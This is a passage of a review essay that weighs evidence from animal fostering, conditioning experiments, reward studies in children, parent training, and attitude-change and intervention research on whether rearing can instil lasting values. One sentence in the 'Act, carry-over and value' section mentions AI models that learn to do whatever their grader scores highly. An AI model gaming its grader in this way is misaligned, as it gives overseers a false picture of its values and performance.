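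Later work has complicated that interpretation. Marshall-Pescini, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *The role of domestication and experience in 'looking back' towards humans*, tested wolves and dogs with similar upbringings, along with pets and free-ranging dogs, and recorded how long each animal persisted at the task. Wolves persisted longest. Animals that gave up early looked back sooner and for longer, whatever their species or experience of people. The difference between wolves and dogs in looking back may therefore partly reflect a difference in persistence. The title of a follow-up by Lazzaroni, Marshall-Pescini and colleagues (2020), *Why do dogs look back at the human in an impossible task?*, goes on to say that researchers may be over-interpreting the behaviour.

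But stubbornness probably doesn't explain everything. *Evidence for the communicative function of human-directed gazing* cites experiments in which dogs looked at people more than wolves did, even when the wolves had had much more human contact. *Explaining Dog Wolf Differences in Utilizing Human Pointing Gestures* (Gácsi, Győri and colleagues, 2009) reports that hand-raised wolves took longer than dogs to make eye contact and struggled more with their handlers, and that wolf pups bit more than puppies. Puppies have also responded more to their owner than to a stranger, while well-socialised wolves showed no such preference. *Cooperative but Dependent* notes other signs, however, that wolves become attached to people. Hand-rearing seems to remove much of a wolf's fear without giving it a dog's interest in people.

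People have raised chimpanzees more like human children than they have wolves. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg took a seven-and-a-half-month-old female called Gua into their home and treated her like their ten-month-old son, Donald. *The mismeasure of ape social cognition* quotes Kellogg as wanting to know how far an ape could go in "absorbing the civilizing influences of the environment". Gua learned to eat with a spoon and for a time obeyed spoken requests better than Donald, but she never spoke. The Kelloggs ended the experiment after nine months.

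Allen and Beatrix Gardner thought speech was the wrong skill to ask of chimpanzees. They raised an infant called Washoe, and later four other chimpanzees, among people who used American Sign Language with them as parents do with deaf children. *Sign Language Studies with Chimpanzees in Sanctuary* reports that all five acquired signs in ways that paralleled human children, and it follows two chimpanzees that still signed in a sanctuary where few people did. The parallel with children is contested. Herbert Terrace, who ran a similar project with a chimpanzee called Nim, concluded that Nim was largely imitating his teachers.

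Washoe's signing was a skill, and is little evidence of what she wanted. The closest evidence on what chimpanzees raised by people want comes from former pets and performers that now live with other chimpanzees. In *The impact of atypical early histories on pet or performer chimpanzees*, those raised mostly among people groomed less and showed less sexual behaviour than chimpanzees raised by their own kind. Their upbringing had made them less sociable with other chimpanzees, but there is no sign that it gave them human concerns. Some writers on AI similarly argue that a loving home would not make a non-human mind human-like. However, the chimpanzees were not randomly assigned to their upbringings, and those raised among people also grew up with few other chimpanzees, so either the human contact or the lack of chimpanzee contact could explain the difference.

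### Does rearing work only through machinery the learner already has?

Fostering does not consistently change habits and leave drives unchanged. Several results fit that pattern, including the tits' feeding places, which followed the foster family, and the foxes' reaction to people, which did not. But fearfulness in rats and mice and sexual preference in great tits also followed the foster family, while nest lining, which seems like a habit, did not.

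A better generalisation might be that rearing works only through mechanisms the animal already has. On this view, a rat pup has a mechanism that sets its fearfulness according to how much touch it gets, which is why stroking with a paintbrush can substitute for a mother's touch. Great tits have a mechanism for learning from their carers what a mate looks like, and flycatchers either lack it or have one that tits can't trigger.

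Put that way, the claim risks being empty, because we can always say that an animal that changed had the machinery and that one that didn't change lacked it. Miller could have made the same complaint about inborn rewards that theorists propose after the fact. To test the claim, we need to know whether an animal has the machinery before we see whether it changes.

Birdsong comes closest to allowing this. Eriksen notes that true songbirds must learn their song from adults, whereas in most sub-oscines, a related group, the song is innate. We should therefore expect foster parents to change the song of true songbirds but not of most sub-oscines. The results from the tits and flycatchers, all true songbirds, support the first part of that prediction. None of these experiments tested the second part by having another species raise a sub-oscine.

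The claim can easily mislead even when it is true, as work with chimpanzees shows. The Gardners used sign language instead of speech and got much further than the Kelloggs had with Gua, drawing on abilities that can't have evolved for signing. Someone who knew only about Gua might reasonably have concluded that chimpanzees have no machinery for learning words from people, when part of the limit was in the Kelloggs' method. This is a real example of Lewontin's point about untried environments.

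When fostering fails to change a behaviour or preference, the young may be unable to learn it, but there are other possible reasons. They may never have seen the behaviour, as with nest lining, or the foster parents may not have differed in the way that mattered, as may be true of the foxes. These reasons fit the flycatchers less well, because they spent their early lives with tits and clearly learned from them, and great tits that were also raised by another species did change their mate preferences. The most likely explanation is an inherited difference in what the two species can learn from a foster parent. This difference would not have shown up in flycatchers raised by their own parents.

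## How far rewards can work against an inherited disposition

Unlike the tits that reared flycatchers, an animal trainer aims for a particular behaviour and rewards it with food. In the mid-twentieth century, many psychologists expected such training to work for almost any act. A Macmillan psychology textbook quotes the learning researcher Gregory Kimble, who wrote in 1956, "Just about any activity of which the organism is capable can be conditioned". He thought the activity could be conditioned to any signal the animal could perceive.

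The claim was plausible because the method worked well. B. F. Skinner trained hungry pigeons to peck a disc, called a key, by giving them a few seconds' access to grain after a peck. In his American Scientist article *The Experimental Analysis of Behavior*, he remarks that food rewards a hungry pigeon and that "we need not inquire why this is so". Lewon and Domjan (2026) report in *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* that therapists in the 1950s and 1960s used the same methods with autistic people and people with intellectual disabilities, and succeeded where other approaches had achieved little.

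### Trained animals that drifted back to instinct

Keller and Marian Breland, two former students of Skinner, trained animals for zoos, shop displays and television commercials. In *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (1961), they report conditioning more than 6,000 animals from 38 species, including reindeer and whales. They also describe a series of failures that nothing in their background had prepared them for.

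One display needed a raccoon to put coins in a money box. The Brelands first gave the raccoon food for picking up a single coin, and it learned this easily. Then they added a metal container and gave food only when the raccoon dropped the coin inside. It rubbed the coin against the container, pulled it back out and clutched it for several seconds before letting go. Finally, they required two coins for each reward. The raccoon spent minutes rubbing the coins together and dipping them into the container, and the rubbing got worse even though it brought no food.

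The Brelands trained pigs to carry large wooden coins to a "piggy bank", usually four or five for one reward. At first the pigs ran back and forth eagerly. But over weeks or months, pig after pig began to drop the coin on the way, root at it and toss it in the air. Eventually a pig took about ten minutes to move four coins six feet. The Brelands suspected a lack of appetite, but making the pigs hungrier did not help. The delays grew so long that a pig could no longer earn enough food in a day.

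Raccoons rub and wash their food in the wild, and pigs root for theirs. The Brelands called the pattern instinctive drift, in which a strong instinct similar to the trained act gradually displaces it, even if this delays or prevents the reward. They blamed three assumptions they had absorbed from behaviourism: that an animal begins training as a blank slate, that differences between species hardly matter, and that animals can learn any response to any signal about equally well.

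These are trainers' observations, without comparison groups or a count of how often training failed. The evidence from the pigs is still persuasive, because the same breakdown recurred in animals that had already mastered the task. But the Brelands could not tell whether the pigs found rooting pleasant enough to compete with the food, as Byrnes's account of inner reward would suggest, or whether it was closer to a reflex.

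### Pigeons that pecked away their food

Experiments on pigeons tested more strictly whether an animal will keep doing something that loses it food. In 1968 Paul Brown and Herbert Jenkins lit a key and then delivered grain whatever the bird did. Of 70 pigeons, 68 pecked the key at some point in 160 trials, and most made their first peck between trials 20 and 40. Reward can't explain the first peck, because no earlier peck had been followed by food. The birds had instead learned that the light predicted food. This is Pavlovian conditioning, named after Ivan Pavlov, whose dogs salivated at signals for food. In operant conditioning, which Skinner studied, the reward depends on what the animal does.

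Williams and Williams set the two kinds of learning against each other in 1969. They lit the key for six seconds and then gave the pigeon grain, unless it had pecked the key during that time. A bird could therefore eat on every trial by leaving the key alone. Ten pigeons were under this rule from the start, so pecking had never earned them food. All ten began to peck, and nine kept doing it. Other pigeons, which had previously earned food by pecking, pecked slightly less under the new rule but continued for more than 1,000 trials.

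In *The Role Of The Response-Reinforcer Contingency In Negative Automaintenance*, Schwartz and Williams used two key colours to test whether the pigeons had noticed that pecking cancelled their food. (Barry Schwartz is not the Schwartz who devised the theory of values.) Pecking a red key cancelled the food, while pecking a white key made no difference, and the researchers matched how often food came with each colour. The pigeons were sensitive to the penalty, but it did not stop them pecking. In *Maintenance Of Keypecking In Pigeons* (1973), a peck could cancel either food or an electric shock, depending on the colour of the key. The birds pecked when it lost them food and did not peck when it would have spared them the shock. Their behaviour depended more on whether food or a shock was coming than on whether pecking helped.

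Lesaint, Sigaud and Khamassi (2014), in *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons*, explain such behaviour as a conflict between two learning systems. One works out the consequences of each act. The other attaches value to objects that predict food and draws the bird towards them, whatever the consequences. In simplified form, with w for the weight of the second system,

pull towards pecking = (1 − w) × (gain from pecking) + w × (attraction of the light).

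Suppose a meal is worth 1, so pecking scores −1 and holding back scores 0. Suppose also that the light's attraction equals the share of recent trials in which food followed it. If a pigeon with w = 0.8 has always got food after the light, its pull towards pecking is 0.2 × (−1) + 0.8 × 1 = 0.6, so it pecks. Its pecks cancel meals, which makes the light less attractive. The pull reaches zero when food follows the light in only a quarter of trials, because 0.2 × (−1) + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0. This pigeon would therefore go on losing about three meals in four. A pigeon with w = 0.2 knows the rule equally well, but its pull starts at −0.6, so it doesn't peck.

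Differences like this might explain why Sanabria and colleagues later found much less persistent pecking than Williams and Williams had. But Sanabria's team also changed the procedure by leaving the light on after a peck. Lesaint and colleagues set the model's parameters by hand to match the results, so the match only weakly supports their explanation. A more useful finding for a trainer is that the urge to peck was easier to redirect than to suppress. Pigeons that could not stop pecking would move their pecks to a second, harmless light if one was available.

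Only some of a pigeon's pecks respond to reward as Skinner expected. Schwartz and Williams (1972), in *Two Different Kinds Of Key Peck In The Pigeon*, found that rewards changed how often birds made long pecks but not how often they made short ones. They proposed that the short pecks come from how pigeons normally feed. Psychologists had used the peck as a model of behaviour controlled by reward, partly because it looked like one simple act.

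### Which acts and signals an animal can learn to use

In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Sara Shettleworth gave hungry hamsters food after they spent two seconds on an act she had chosen. Food greatly increased digging, rearing up on the hind legs, and scrabbling at the walls with the forepaws. It had little or no effect on how often the hamsters washed their faces, scratched themselves or left scent marks.

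Hunger and strange surroundings make hamsters groom less, which could have hidden an effect of reward on grooming. Shettleworth (1978), in *Reinforcement and the organization of behavior in golden hamsters*, therefore tested well-fed animals in their home cages, using sunflower seeds as the reward. Before training, they washed about as much as they scrabbled. After training, hamsters that earned seeds by scrabbling or rearing routinely collected 90 or more in a 20-minute session, while those rewarded for washing their faces did so only slightly more than before. The results were similar when the reward was strips of nest paper. Shettleworth then sprayed some hamsters with water, which made them wash much more, but rewarding washing with paper did not increase it further.

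The hamsters had learned something of the connection between washing and seeds. Most of those that earned seeds this way came to stand near the feeder and make very brief washing movements, though they needed several of these for one seed. Shettleworth suggested that expecting food inhibited the washing that produced it. Face washing does respond to some consequences, since punishment reduced it more than it reduced rearing.

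Kimble's claim also covered signals. John Garcia and Robert Koelling tested this part of it in 1966, using punishments instead of rewards. When rats licked a spout, they got sweetened water, along with light and noise. The researchers then shocked the feet of some rats and made others ill with radiation or a drug. Later they tested the taste separately from the light and noise. The shocked rats avoided the light and noise much more than the taste, and the sick rats did the reverse.

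The reversal rules out two simpler explanations. If rats just learned about tastes more easily, both groups should have avoided the taste more, and if illness were just a harsher punishment, the sick rats should have avoided everything more than the other group did. Garcia (1981) recalled that several journals rejected the paper, and that his team then got the same result with the taste and size of food pellets.

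Critics had a better objection, which Domjan (2015) explains in *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*. Illness makes rats wary of any new taste for a while, and shock makes them wary of lights and noises, even if the rats have learned no association. Domjan and Van Miller therefore gave every trained rat both a shock and an illness on different days, but only one of the two followed the taste or the light. When they tested the rats days later, those that had been shocked after the light or fallen ill after the taste avoided that light or taste almost completely. Pairing the light with illness or the taste with shock had no effect.

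Seligman (1980) argues that evolution has "prepared" animals to connect some events, left them unprepared to connect others, and made them "contraprepared" for those they find especially hard to connect. These differences are a matter of degree, since other researchers have taught rats to link taste with shock under different conditions. Still, a trainer who tried only shocks might conclude that rats can't learn to refuse sweet water.

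### How often shaping fails

Supporters of conditioning can reply that shaping usually works, and the Brelands did not want to disparage it. In one exhibit, chickens had to peck plastic capsules containing toys off the end of a slide. About a fifth of the birds instead dragged the capsules into the cage and pounded them on the floor, but most of the rest learned the task quickly.

The failures also cluster where the reward triggers a competing instinct. Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) point out that the intruding behaviour in the Brelands' animals was closely linked to food and appeared before the food did, in response to objects that had previously meant nothing to the animals. That looks like Pavlovian conditioning, which would mean that a pig roots at a coin because the coin has become a signal for food. Lewon and Domjan describe a supporting experiment in which rats licked and gnawed a lever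 when its appearance signalled food, but mostly sniffed and pawed it when its appearance signalled pleasant brain stimulation. If the reward determines which instinct intrudes, a trainer may be able to avoid the conflict by changing the reward.

Changing the layout can work too. Some of the Brelands' chickens played a miniature baseball game by pulling a loop that swung a bat. They played well from inside a cage, but when the Brelands removed the cage to take photographs, the birds chased the ball all over the field.

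Successful tricks are weaker evidence for the reply than they seem, because trainers can choose tricks that suit the animal. UCA's *Evolutionary Influences* notes that the Brelands' animals seldom performed behaviour that was new to them. A duck that seemed to play the guitar was dabbling at the strings, as ducks do for food. The Brelands' dancing chicken came from a failed attempt to make a chicken stand on a platform for 12 to 15 seconds. More than half the birds scratched at the platform vigorously, so the Brelands presented the scratching as a dance. Therapists who teach a child to speak or get dressed can't change the goal so freely, so their successes are better evidence, although children are well equipped to learn both.

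The reply explains the hamster results less well. Expecting food might well interrupt washing, but washing also failed to increase when the reward was nest paper. Shettleworth lists more ordinary possible reasons for this, including that hamsters mostly wash in the nest, which in these cages was well away from the paper.

### Act, carry-over and value

Successful training may change only the rewarded act, as when a boy shares his toys for stickers. The change may also carry over to settings without rewards, as when he shares at a friend's house. Or the learner may come to value the thing itself, and so pursue it in new ways and give up other things for it. This has probably happened if the boy starts to notice when another child is left out, and minds. Good conduct under reward is weak evidence of a value, as shown by AI models that learn to do whatever their grader scores highly.

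| Experiment | The act | Carry-over | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Brelands' raccoon and pigs | Changed, then broke down | The Brelands report no test without food | No sign of one; the coins drew out old food-seeking habits |
| Williams and Williams's pigeons | Pecking persisted although it cost food | Pecks could move to a harmless light | The light seems to have become attractive in itself |
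| Shettleworth's hamsters | Scrabbling and rearing rose; washing barely did | Bouts of washing stayed short when the seeds stopped | The experiments did not measure this |
| Garcia and Koelling's rats | Rats drank less when the cue suited the punishment | In later work, sick rats also avoided the place where the sweet-tasting spout had been | Possibly a new dislike of the taste |

### Rewards for things people already like

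The animal experiments tested whether a reward can overcome an inclination. In people, psychologists have found that a reward can also weaken an inclination it was meant to support. In 1973 Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett published *Undermining Children's Intrinsic Interest with Extrinsic Reward*, a study of 51 nursery-school children who liked drawing with felt-tip pens. They promised one group a "Good Player" certificate for drawing, surprised a second group with the same certificate afterwards, and gave a third group nothing. One to two weeks later, they put the pens out in the classroom and watched what the children chose to do. Children who had expected the certificate spent about 9 per cent of their time drawing, compared with 18 per cent for those surprised with it and 17 per cent for those who got nothing.

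The children given a surprise prize had drawn with the same pens and received the same prize, so neither boredom with the pens nor the prize itself explains the drop. Lepper and his colleagues thought that children who expected a prize came to see drawing as a way to get it. In terms of the three outcomes, the promise got the children to draw but reduced the carry-over. It may also have lowered how much they valued drawing, though time at a table is a rough measure of that and a week or two is a short follow-up.

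Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello reported a similar effect on helping in *Extrinsic Rewards Undermine Altruistic Tendencies in 20-Month-Olds* (2008). Toddlers could help an adult by handing over something out of reach. Each time they helped, some received a small toy, some received praise, and others received nothing. When the rewards stopped, those who had been getting toys helped in only about half of trials, while the other two groups still helped in more than 80%. The toddlers did not need a reward to begin with. However, some of the drop may reflect disappointment at getting no toy rather than a weaker wish to help.

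Reviewers have disagreed about how generally rewards reduce people's interest in a task. In 1994 Judy Cameron and David Pierce combined about 100 experiments and concluded that rewards do not generally reduce interest. Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan replied in 1999 with a meta-analysis of 128 experiments. They found that promising people a tangible reward for working on a task lowered the time they later chose to spend on it by 0.40 standard deviations. A drop of that size would move a typical person from the 50th percentile of an unrewarded group to about the 34th. Praise increased later interest, though less reliably in children than in students.

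In 2001 Cameron, Pierce and Katherine Banko responded with an analysis of 145 studies. They too found that when people already enjoyed a task, tangible rewards reduced their later interest if they expected the rewards and got them for little more than taking part. But when the task was dull, rewards increased the time people later chose to spend on it. The two camps therefore agree on the result for nursery-school children who liked drawing, and disagree mainly on how much it matters elsewhere. The finding about dull tasks is more relevant to instilling a new value, because the learner has little interest to lose. Most of these experiments gave rewards only briefly and measured interest soon afterwards, so they can't show whether years of reward would build a lasting priority.

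### Callous children and parent training

The adoption study of callous two-year-olds did not show whether praise made children less callous or was only a response to good behaviour. Trials of parent training come closer to answering this, because researchers change what the parents do. Therapists typically teach parents to praise and reward good behaviour, and to respond to bad behaviour calmly and consistently, often with a short time-out. *Have parenting programs for disruptive child behavior become less effective?* (2025) covers 244 randomised trials with 28,916 families. The estimated effects shrank over the first few decades and have since been stable.

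Children with callous-unemotional traits may inherit a weaker response to other people's attempts to socialise them, so researchers had reasons to expect parent training to help them less. In 2005 David Hawes and Mark Dadds followed 56 young boys whose parents took a ten-week course. In the first part, parents learned to reward good behaviour, and boys with and without these traits improved about equally. In the second, parents learned to use time-outs, and mainly the boys without the traits improved further. The boys with the traits also reacted to time-outs with less emotion. Disapproval and time-outs have little effect on a child who doesn't much mind them, but a treat or a privilege can still matter to him.

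Later evidence on conduct is more encouraging. In a 2023 meta-analysis of 60 studies, Perlstein and colleagues found that treatment reduced disruptive behaviour by about one standard deviation both in children with callous-unemotional traits and in those without. Some of the studies had no untreated group, so part of that improvement might have happened without treatment. The children with these traits behaved worse than the others both before and after treatment. On average, treatment had no clear effect on the traits themselves. Treatments that targeted parenting did reduce them, but only by about 0.2 standard deviations.

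Gains made during treatment may not last. Fleming, Neo and Briggs compared a standard programme with a version for callous children that coaches parents in warmth, relies more on reward than on punishment, and teaches emotional skills. In the three months after treatment, the standard group's conduct worsened by 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations relative to the adapted group's. This comparison concerns whether gains last after the course ends, though parents may have kept up the rewards at home.

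*Treatment Outcomes of Children with Primary Versus Secondary Callous-Unemotional Traits* examined 45 children aged 3 to 7 who had been through the adapted programme. The researchers expected the anxious children to do better, but those with little anxiety were the ones who kept their gains. Neither group improved in affective empathy, which means feeling something of what another person feels. Of everything these studies measured, empathy is probably the closest to valuing other people's welfare. A child can learn to apologise and stop hitting without becoming any more upset when someone else cries.

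More recent results are somewhat encouraging. *Pilot RCT integrating PMT and emotion coaching for children with callous-unemotional traits* (2026) found that children's conduct and callous-unemotional traits both improved after their parents received training, whether or not the parents also learned to coach them about emotions. Because both groups received parent training, the trial can't show how much the children would have improved without it.

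A course also takes up only a few weeks of a childhood. Paz, Vogel and colleagues (2026) used 74 measures of parenting, taken from age six months to seven and a half years, to predict callous-unemotional traits at 12 to 14 (*Using machine learning to identify parenting features prospectively related to callous-unemotional traits*). Together the measures explained 8.2 per cent of the variation, after allowing for the children's traits at age four. Ten of the 14 best predictors concerned warmth and responsiveness. If parenting caused all of that 8.2 per cent, a home one standard deviation better on the combined measures would lower a child's callousness by √0.082, or about 0.29 standard deviations. The true effect could be smaller, because of passive gene–environment correlation, or larger, because the researchers can't have measured everything parents do.

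## Social change and programmes that moved people's values

Parent training works on one family at a time, but the views of a whole country sometimes change within a few decades. American opinion on same-sex relationships is a well-documented example. Heritability does not prevent such change, because it describes only differences between people.

The General Social Survey, which the research organisation NORC has run since 1972, asks American adults whether sexual relations between two adults of the same sex are always wrong, almost always wrong, wrong only sometimes, or not wrong at all. The percentages below come from the raw counts in the *homosex* table, named after the survey's label for the question, and exclude people who gave no answer.

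| Year | Not wrong at all | Always or almost always wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 11% | 79% |
| 1990 | 13% | 81% |
| 2000 | 29% | 63% |
| 2010 | 42% | 50% |
| 2018 | 57% | 37% |
| 2021 | 62% | 31% |
| 2022 | 61% | 32% |

*Sexual morality*, which includes data from the latest wave (2024), estimates that opposition fell by almost 50 percentage points in the 30 years after 1990 and has risen slightly since 2020. According to NORC's *America's Social Mirror* (2025), the 2022 and 2024 waves combined face-to-face interviews with web questionnaires. People may answer a sensitive question differently online, so the small recent rise is less certain than the large earlier fall.

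The share of Americans who oppose sex before marriage fell from about 47 per cent in 1972 to about 20 per cent, but nearly all Americans still think adultery is wrong, as they did fifty years ago. *Sexual morality* suggests that objections based on concrete harm may be more stable than those based on religion or social norms.

### Changing minds and changing generations

A society's average views can change because people change their minds, or because older people die and younger people with different views reach adulthood. The second process is called cohort replacement, where a cohort is everyone born in the same year or period. The General Social Survey mostly questions different people each time, but researchers can still compare people born in 1950 who answered in 1990 with people born that year who answered in 2010.

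Kranjac and Wagmiller (2021), in *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships*, use a method that the sociologist Glenn Firebaugh published in 1989. It fits the equation

acceptance = a + b × (survey year) + c × (birth year).

Change within cohorts is b times the number of years between surveys. Change from replacement is c times the rise in the average birth year of the people surveyed. Suppose acceptance rises by 1 point a year within every cohort and is half a point higher for each later birth year. If the average birth year rises by 18 years over a 20-year period, change within cohorts contributes 20 points and replacement contributes 9.

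Earlier studies that Kranjac and Wagmiller cite found that acceptance of same-sex relationships rose much more through change within cohorts than through younger cohorts replacing older ones. *Sexual morality* attributes more of the rise to replacement than those studies did, but it also finds that, of the four sexual topics it covers, views on same-sex relations changed by far the most within cohorts.

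Replacement can't be the whole explanation. Roughly half of the adults alive in 2021 had already been adults in 1990, when 81 per cent of those surveyed were opposed. If they had all kept their views, national opposition in 2021 would have been about 40 per cent even if every younger adult approved, or slightly lower because those still alive had been among the younger and more tolerant adults in 1990. Actual opposition was 31 per cent, and some of it came from younger people, so millions of adults must have changed their minds.

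### How much adults lastingly change

Most other attitudes seem to behave differently. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, examined 183 measures of attitudes and behaviour, from views on abortion to church attendance. They used a part of the General Social Survey that questioned the same people three times, two years apart, between 2006 and 2014.

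A person who gives a new answer may have changed their mind, or may have misread the question or had a bad week. Kiley and Vaisey separated these possibilities by asking which of the first two answers better predicted the third:

third answer = α + β × [φ × (second answer) + (1 − φ) × (first answer)].

Here β measures how predictable people's answers are, and φ is the weight on the second answer. If people have a settled view and their answers only vary temporarily around it, the first two answers predict the third equally well, so φ is 0.5. If people make lasting changes, the second answer is the better predictor and φ moves towards 1.

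One question asked whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after a rape. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first two interviews. If none of these changes had been lasting, about 129 people should have kept the new answer at the third interview, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey take the difference of about 18 people, less than 1 per cent of the sample, as evidence of lasting change. This figure is probably too low, because some of the expected 129 would also have really changed their minds. If everyone who had lastingly changed their mind kept the new answer, there were about 37 such people, or 1.6 per cent of the sample.

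Kiley and Vaisey report that about 40 per cent of the measures showed no lasting change. On most of the others, less than 1 per cent of people showed lasting change, and the figure did not exceed 5 per cent on any measure. On some questions, such as whether most people can be trusted, only people aged 30 or under showed lasting change.

All six questions on gay rights were exceptions, with evidence of lasting change on each. Support for legalising marijuana also rose a great deal in those years, but Kiley and Vaisey found that this was mainly because younger generations replaced older ones. They suggest that gay marriage was different because it was so prominent and because political leaders changed their position on it.

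The same two researchers later applied another statistical method to the same data in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021). Settled views were the better explanation in 71 per cent of 536 comparisons and lasting change in 16 per cent, while the rest were inconclusive. Only three measures showed lasting change in every group of respondents: reading a newspaper, going to bars and having a gun at home, which continues until someone gets rid of the gun.

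These results cover short periods, and small changes can add up over longer ones. If 1 per cent of adults change their minds every two years, always in the same direction and never the same people twice, 15 per cent will have changed their minds after 30 years. The first method also ignores any shift that moves everyone's answers equally, and such a shift could change the average without affecting heritability. However, Vaisey and Kiley found that most of the measures were compatible with no change in the average over four years, so they probably did not miss many large shifts.

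*Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) cites growing evidence from long-running surveys that attitudes and values change after major life transitions. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, which covers 609 measures in five countries, finds that change within individuals is common but generally small.

This result only partly supports Byrnes, who cited gay marriage as evidence that adults keep revising what they care about. Many adults did change their minds about gay rights, but they rarely change them about other things. Perhaps most people never encounter a reason to reconsider. Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey (2024), in *Opinions on hard-to-discuss topics change more via cohort replacement*, compared 56 questions across eight countries and found that views on more sensitive subjects changed more through younger generations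 replacing older ones. People who avoid a subject have fewer chances to hear an argument that might change their minds.

### Did Americans' values change, or only their opinions?

People can change their attitudes without changing their values. Kranjac and Wagmiller describe how public debate about gay rights moved from religion and morality towards civil rights and equality, while more people came to know someone openly gay. A woman who had always cared about fairness might start to see gay rights as a matter of fairness, and change her survey answer without caring about fairness any more than before. That would explain how opinion could move so quickly. But some people may also have come to care less about tradition, and the survey question can't distinguish between these explanations.

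The new attitudes can change too. Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) reports that support for legal same-sex marriage rose from 27 per cent in 1996 to 71 per cent in 2022, then fell to 65 per cent by May 2026. Among Republicans it fell from 55 to 37 per cent in four years, much too fast for cohort replacement to explain. Some of that fall may come from people joining or leaving the party, since Kiley and Vaisey found that party membership was among the things people were most likely to change lastingly.

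Young people's attitudes may be especially easy to change in either direction. Charlesworth, Doyle and Banaji (2026), in *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes V*, analysed online bias tests taken by 2.5 million Americans between 2021 and 2024. Bias against gay people increased after years of decline. Across the groups studied, younger people, who had previously shown the largest falls in bias, now showed larger increases than older people. The participants were volunteers, so they may not represent the country, although the researchers adjusted for changes in who took part.

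### A mentor for a year, or a place in preschool

National trends have many causes, but in an experiment researchers can change just one part of people's surroundings. Assigning people to groups at random makes the groups similar, on average, in their genes and the rest of their surroundings, so any later difference between them must come from the programme or from luck.

Kosse, Deckers and colleagues studied a German mentoring programme called Baloo and You in *The Formation of Prosociality* (2020). They recruited families in Cologne and Bonn with children aged about seven to nine. They offered a mentor to about 210 randomly chosen disadvantaged children and used about 380 others as a control group. The mentors, mostly university students, spent an afternoon a week with the child for up to a year. They cooked, played or went on outings together, and the mentors gave no lessons in generosity.

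The researchers combined three measures of prosociality, meaning concern for other people and a readiness to help and trust them. The children divided tokens, which they could exchange for toys, between themselves and another child. They also answered questions about trusting people, and their mothers reported how often the children helped and shared. The offer of a mentor raised the combined score by roughly a quarter of a standard deviation, enough to close much of the gap with children from better-off homes. The effect, which CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's database of programme evaluations, classes as small, was still present two years after the mentoring ended.

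Kosse and colleagues also found that children were more prosocial if their mothers were, and if mother and child did more together. Passive gene–environment correlation could explain these links, but it can't explain the effect of the mentors.

Of the programmes here, this one offers the best evidence of a change in something like a value, because the effect appeared in different kinds of measure and outlasted the mentor's visits. But the mothers knew whether their children had been offered a mentor, which may have biased their reports. The token game avoids this problem, but giving away a few tokens is only a small sacrifice for a child.

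Preschool can also affect what children think is fair. Cappelen, List and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Early-Childhood Education on Social Preferences*, followed children from Chicago Heights, a poor suburb of Chicago. At three or four, the children had been in an experiment that randomly offered their families a full-time preschool place, a programme that taught parents how to help their child learn and paid them to take part, or neither. When the children were seven or eight, the researchers had them divide real rewards in several situations, including some in which the children gained nothing themselves.

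Children who had gone to preschool were more likely to favour equal shares, while those whose parents had taken the course put more weight on a larger total reward, even if the shares were unequal. If early education simply made children kinder or more mature, both programmes should have pushed them the same way. Neither was meant to teach a view of fairness, so children apparently picked up these views from what they did and saw during the programmes.

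The choices are better evidence of the children's values than a promise to share would be, because they followed a principle and some did not affect the children's own rewards. But the children might apply the principle only in games with tokens, and the researchers measured it years before adulthood. If Harris is right about peer groups, a new school and new friends could easily change it.

### Therapy and cash in Liberia

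Adults can change too, even those who already live by crime. For *Reducing Crime and Violence*, Blattman, Jamison and Sheridan (2017) recruited 999 men in Monrovia, the capital of Liberia, many of whom stole, sold drugs or got into fights. They randomly assigned the men to be offered eight weeks of group therapy, a $200 grant, both or neither.

The therapy was a form of cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and change habitual thoughts and reactions. The leaders, some of whom were men who had once lived the same way, taught the participants to control their anger and plan ahead, and encouraged them to see themselves as ordinary members of society. Between sessions the participants practised this by cutting their hair, dressing differently and visiting places such as banks and supermarkets.

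Therapy alone and cash alone both reduced crime and violence at first, but the effects shrank within a year. When the cash came after therapy, the large reduction lasted. The researchers suspect that the money gave men time to keep practising their new way of life before they had to earn a living again. A lasting rise in income is an unlikely explanation, because the grant affected incomes only briefly, even though most men did not waste it.

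Blattman, Chaskel and colleagues (2023) traced 833 of the men ten years after the programme and reported the results in *Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Reduces Crime and Violence over Ten Years*. Men who had received both therapy and cash were still about half as likely as the control group to be involved in theft or drug selling. Therapy alone had smaller and less certain effects. The men at the highest risk had benefited most.

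Most of this evidence is self-reported, and therapy might have taught the men to give respectable answers. To check, the researchers had staff spend several days getting to know some of the men soon after the programme, and found no sign that those who had received therapy hid more of their crimes. After ten years, there is also less reason to give false answers, and they are harder to keep up.

The men's conduct clearly changed, and in the first study so did their patience and their view of themselves. It is less clear whether they came to care more about the people they had robbed. A man may stop stealing because he wants his neighbours to respect him, and he may have wanted that all along without seeing how to get it. In Byrnes's terms, the therapy may have shown him a way of life that his reward function already favoured.

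### New textbooks in China

Between 2004 and 2010, China changed its high-school politics lessons, with provinces introducing the new textbooks in different years. Cantoni, Chen and colleagues used this difference in timing in *Curriculum and Ideology* (2017). They surveyed about 2,000 students at Peking University, some of whom had used the old books and some the new.

Comparing these students directly would mix the effect of the textbooks with differences between provinces and school years, so the researchers compared changes instead. Suppose trust in officials rises by 3 points from one year's intake to the next in provinces that kept the old books, and by 8 points in provinces that switched. The researchers would attribute the extra 5 points to the new books, provided that nothing else changed in the switching provinces at the same time.

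As the government had intended, the new curriculum made students more trusting of government officials, more inclined to see China as democratic and more sceptical of free markets. It was less successful in changing their views on the environment and ethnic minorities. The students had left school up to about four years earlier, so they were not just repeating recent lessons.

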